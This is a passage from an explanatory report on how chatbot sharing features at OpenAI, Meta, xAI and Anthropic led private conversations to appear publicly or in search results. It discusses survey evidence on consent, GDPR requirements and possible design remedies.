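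Yet the respondents did not expect complete privacy. When asked whether their chats would stay private, they gave an average of 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Tobac may still be right that people don't anticipate particular features, because someone who distrusts a company's data handling might not expect their chats to appear in Google results.

Each respondent also judged 30 vignettes, short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had been asked for consent. This produced 9,000 judgments of how appropriate the sharing was and another 9,000 of how concerning it was.

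Consent had a small effect on how appropriate respondents found the sharing, while the recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect. Respondents rated sharing about 4 points less appropriate when nobody had told them about the data collection than when someone had asked for their consent in advance. Ratings were almost the same when they were told but not asked. Even with consent requested, chats anonymised and personal details removed, the predicted rating was about 41, so respondents still leaned towards calling the sharing inappropriate.

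This is only modest evidence that users of the checkbox cared about being told where their chats would go. Tran and colleagues did not ask about shared links or search engines, and giving chats to a hospital or technology company differs from publishing them. Their sample also had higher proportions of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population.

### What EU data protection law requires

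The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has separate rules for defaults and for consent. Under Article 25(2), which covers defaults, a company must ensure that personal data do not become accessible "to an indefinite number of natural persons" unless the individual intervenes. A checkbox that starts empty appears to meet this rule, because Marta, the hypothetical nurse who shared a letter to her landlord, would have kept it out of Google by leaving the box alone.

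Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Ticking a box is a clear action, and the agreement was fairly specific because this box dealt only with search listings. But it may not have been informed. If Marta thought the tick would help her brother open the link, she did not knowingly agree to a public listing, even though ticking the box satisfies Article 25(2)'s requirement that she intervene. Article 7(1) also requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. A record of the tick would prove that Marta clicked, but not that she had enough information to understand the result.

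OpenAI might not have relied on consent, since the GDPR permits other legal grounds, such as a contract with the user or a legitimate interest. OpenAI did not name a legal ground in its statement on withdrawing the feature. Any of these grounds would still have required it to tell users clearly what it was doing with their data.

People named in someone else's chat did not consent to its publication. Marta's conversation mentions her divorce, and therefore her former husband, who never saw the sharing dialog. Under Article 4(11), a person consents to the use of data about themselves, so Marta could not consent for him. Even if she fully understood the checkbox, OpenAI would have needed another legal ground for publishing his details. It is also less clear that the design satisfied Article 25(2) in his case, because the person who intervened was Marta.

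News reports on the incident don't mention any regulator or court investigating or ruling on the discoverable option. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, noted that mishandling personal information may violate the GDPR but did not report any legal case.

### How other chatbots handled the same choice

Meta, xAI and Anthropic each exposed users' conversations through sharing features, with quite different designs.

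| Design | What the user did | Warning | Instructions to crawlers | What was exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, June 2025 | Tapped Share, then posted to a public feed | A notice that posts are public, apparently added after press coverage | Indexing allowed | Medical and legal questions, some traceable to social media accounts |
| Grok, August 2025 | Clicked Share to create a link | None | Indexing allowed | More than 370,000 chats, some with uploaded files |
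| Claude, September 2025 | Clicked Share to create a link | None about publication | Robots.txt block | Just under 600 chats, some with names and work emails |
| Claude, July 2026 | Chose "Anyone with a link" | No search warning reported | Robots.txt block, with a noindex header behind it | Hundreds of chats, some with health details or home addresses |

The Meta AI app had a public "Discover" feed. Android Authority's *Meta AI’s public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reported that some users seemed to think the Share button saved their chats privately. Graphic Online's *Meta AI searches made public* relayed the BBC's finding that strangers could identify users by tracing their usernames and profile pictures to other accounts. Tobac called the gap between users' expectations and reality "a huge user experience and security problem".

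Meta then added a warning that posts were "public and visible to everyone". The warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared, according to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*. Beebom's *Meta AI App Now Warns Users Before Sharing Private Interactions* reported that the post button also stayed grey until the user tapped the screen again. *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026) later said that the users had ignored or misunderstood a disclaimer, but Engadget and Beebom describe this warning as a response to earlier posts.

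xAI gave Grok users no separate choice about search engines. *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) reported that clicking Share created a link and also opened the page to indexing, without any warning. The pages included medical and psychological questions, at least one password, and uploaded images and spreadsheets. A professional AI researcher who had shared a chat with his team was surprised to learn that Google had indexed it. This design is much harder to defend than OpenAI's, because users' only "agreement" to publication was clicking a button that seemed to create a private link.

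In 2025, Anthropic did not offer to list Claude chats in search engines, and its robots.txt file disallowed crawling them. Google nevertheless listed just under 600 by its own estimate, according to *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* (Martin, 2025). Anthropic said this happened only because users had posted the links online. One identifiable user told Martin that they had not posted theirs. Somebody else could have posted it, so a publicly posted link doesn't establish that the chat's creator agreed. Anthropic kept uploaded files private, although Claude's replies sometimes quoted from them.

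In July 2026, shared Claude chats again appeared in search results. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, wrote that the chats reportedly included names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys. The law firm Mishcon de Reya described the exposure as unintended disclosure rather than a cyber-attack. Anthropic again attributed the listings to links that people had posted in public, and said it did not give search engines directories of shared chats.

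WIRED sampled the exposed pages and found no noindex tag, but on 27 July Search Engine Journal found a noindex header on pages that Anthropic's robots.txt file blocked crawlers from visiting. Both findings could be correct, because a site can put the instruction in a header instead of the page's code, or Anthropic may have added the header after WIRED looked.

Google had stopped showing the chats by Monday 27 July, but Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude, still appeared in results. Search Engine Journal noted that Anthropic publishes artifacts separately from chats, so a user who unshares a chat must also unpublish any artifact made in it.

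### Which remedies would have helped?

No source reports a controlled test of any of these remedies on ChatGPT's dialog. Some have partial evidence from elsewhere.

The simplest change is plainer wording. OpenAI could have written "Let strangers find this chat on Google and other search engines." This would avoid the jargon and the ambiguity of "web searches", but would discourage a few people who would have been happy to publish. It would not help anyone who doesn't read the label. Willison considered the wording on Meta's "Post to feed" button very clear, and used the app as an example of how, among millions of users, some will click without understanding. But he took his screenshot in August, and acknowledged that Meta might have rewritten the text since the accidental posts in June.

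A separate publishing step would keep people from ticking a box to publish while trying to send a link. The sharing window would only create links, and anyone who wanted a public audience would open another menu. Fewer people would publish, which would undermine OpenAI's aim of helping people discover useful conversations. An extra click isn't enough, since OpenAI already required two steps and Meta told Engadget that posting to its feed deliberately took several. After Meta added its warning, the feed seemed to contain fewer text conversations. This is the closest thing to a test of added friction, but the bad publicity could also explain the apparent drop.

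A preview would help users who had forgotten what was in a long chat. ChatGPT already previewed the snapshot on desktop browsers, but before the user reached the checkbox. A better version would appear after the user ticked the box and show the page as a stranger would see it, with a sample Google result above it. It would take longer to use, and OpenAI would have to design it for small phone screens. No published evidence shows whether it would change anyone's mind.

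Mollaeefar and colleagues propose scanning chats for private information before users share them, warning users about privacy in real time, and explaining more clearly how permanent and discoverable shared links are. A scan could flag the address in Marta's letter. It is also the only remedy here that could draw attention to other people's details. The researchers' own detector missed nearly a third of the conversations with disclosures and raised some false alarms. If a scan made similar errors, users might learn to dismiss its warnings, or take a clean result as proof that a chat was safe. The researchers tested how well the model detected disclosures, but not whether a warning would stop people from sharing.

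People also forget what they have shared, and expiring links would address that. If Marta's link had lasted 30 days from 20 June, it would have stopped working ten days before Fast Company's report. But it would also have broken for any recipient who still needed it, and expiry would break links in forum posts and academic papers too. An archive could have saved the page before it expired. Nobody has measured how much exposure an expiry date would prevent.

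A noindex instruction on every shared page would have stopped Google from listing the chats, whatever users understood. This design has the best practical evidence. OpenAI adopted it by 2 August and the chats soon disappeared from Google, although OpenAI also appears to have used removal requests. People who wanted strangers to find their chats would lose that option. The instruction also works only if robots.txt lets crawlers read it, as Anthropic's second exposure showed, and it doesn't affect web archives or anyone who already has the link.

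If OpenAI had wanted to keep public listing, the best design would have combined noindex on ordinary shared links with a separate, plainly worded publishing step. This would have protected people who only wanted to send a link while still letting others publish their conversations. The Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition about Meta's feed, asked the company to notify people who had already published by mistake and explain how to delete their posts permanently. OpenAI knew which accounts had created the links, so it could have done the same with little difficulty beyond some embarrassment.

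OpenAI could also have checked whether people understood the checkbox before releasing it widely. It could have asked 300 users who ticked the box, "Who can now find your chat?" If 10% had answered wrongly, the margin of error would have been about 3.4 percentage points, precise enough to show that the label needed work.
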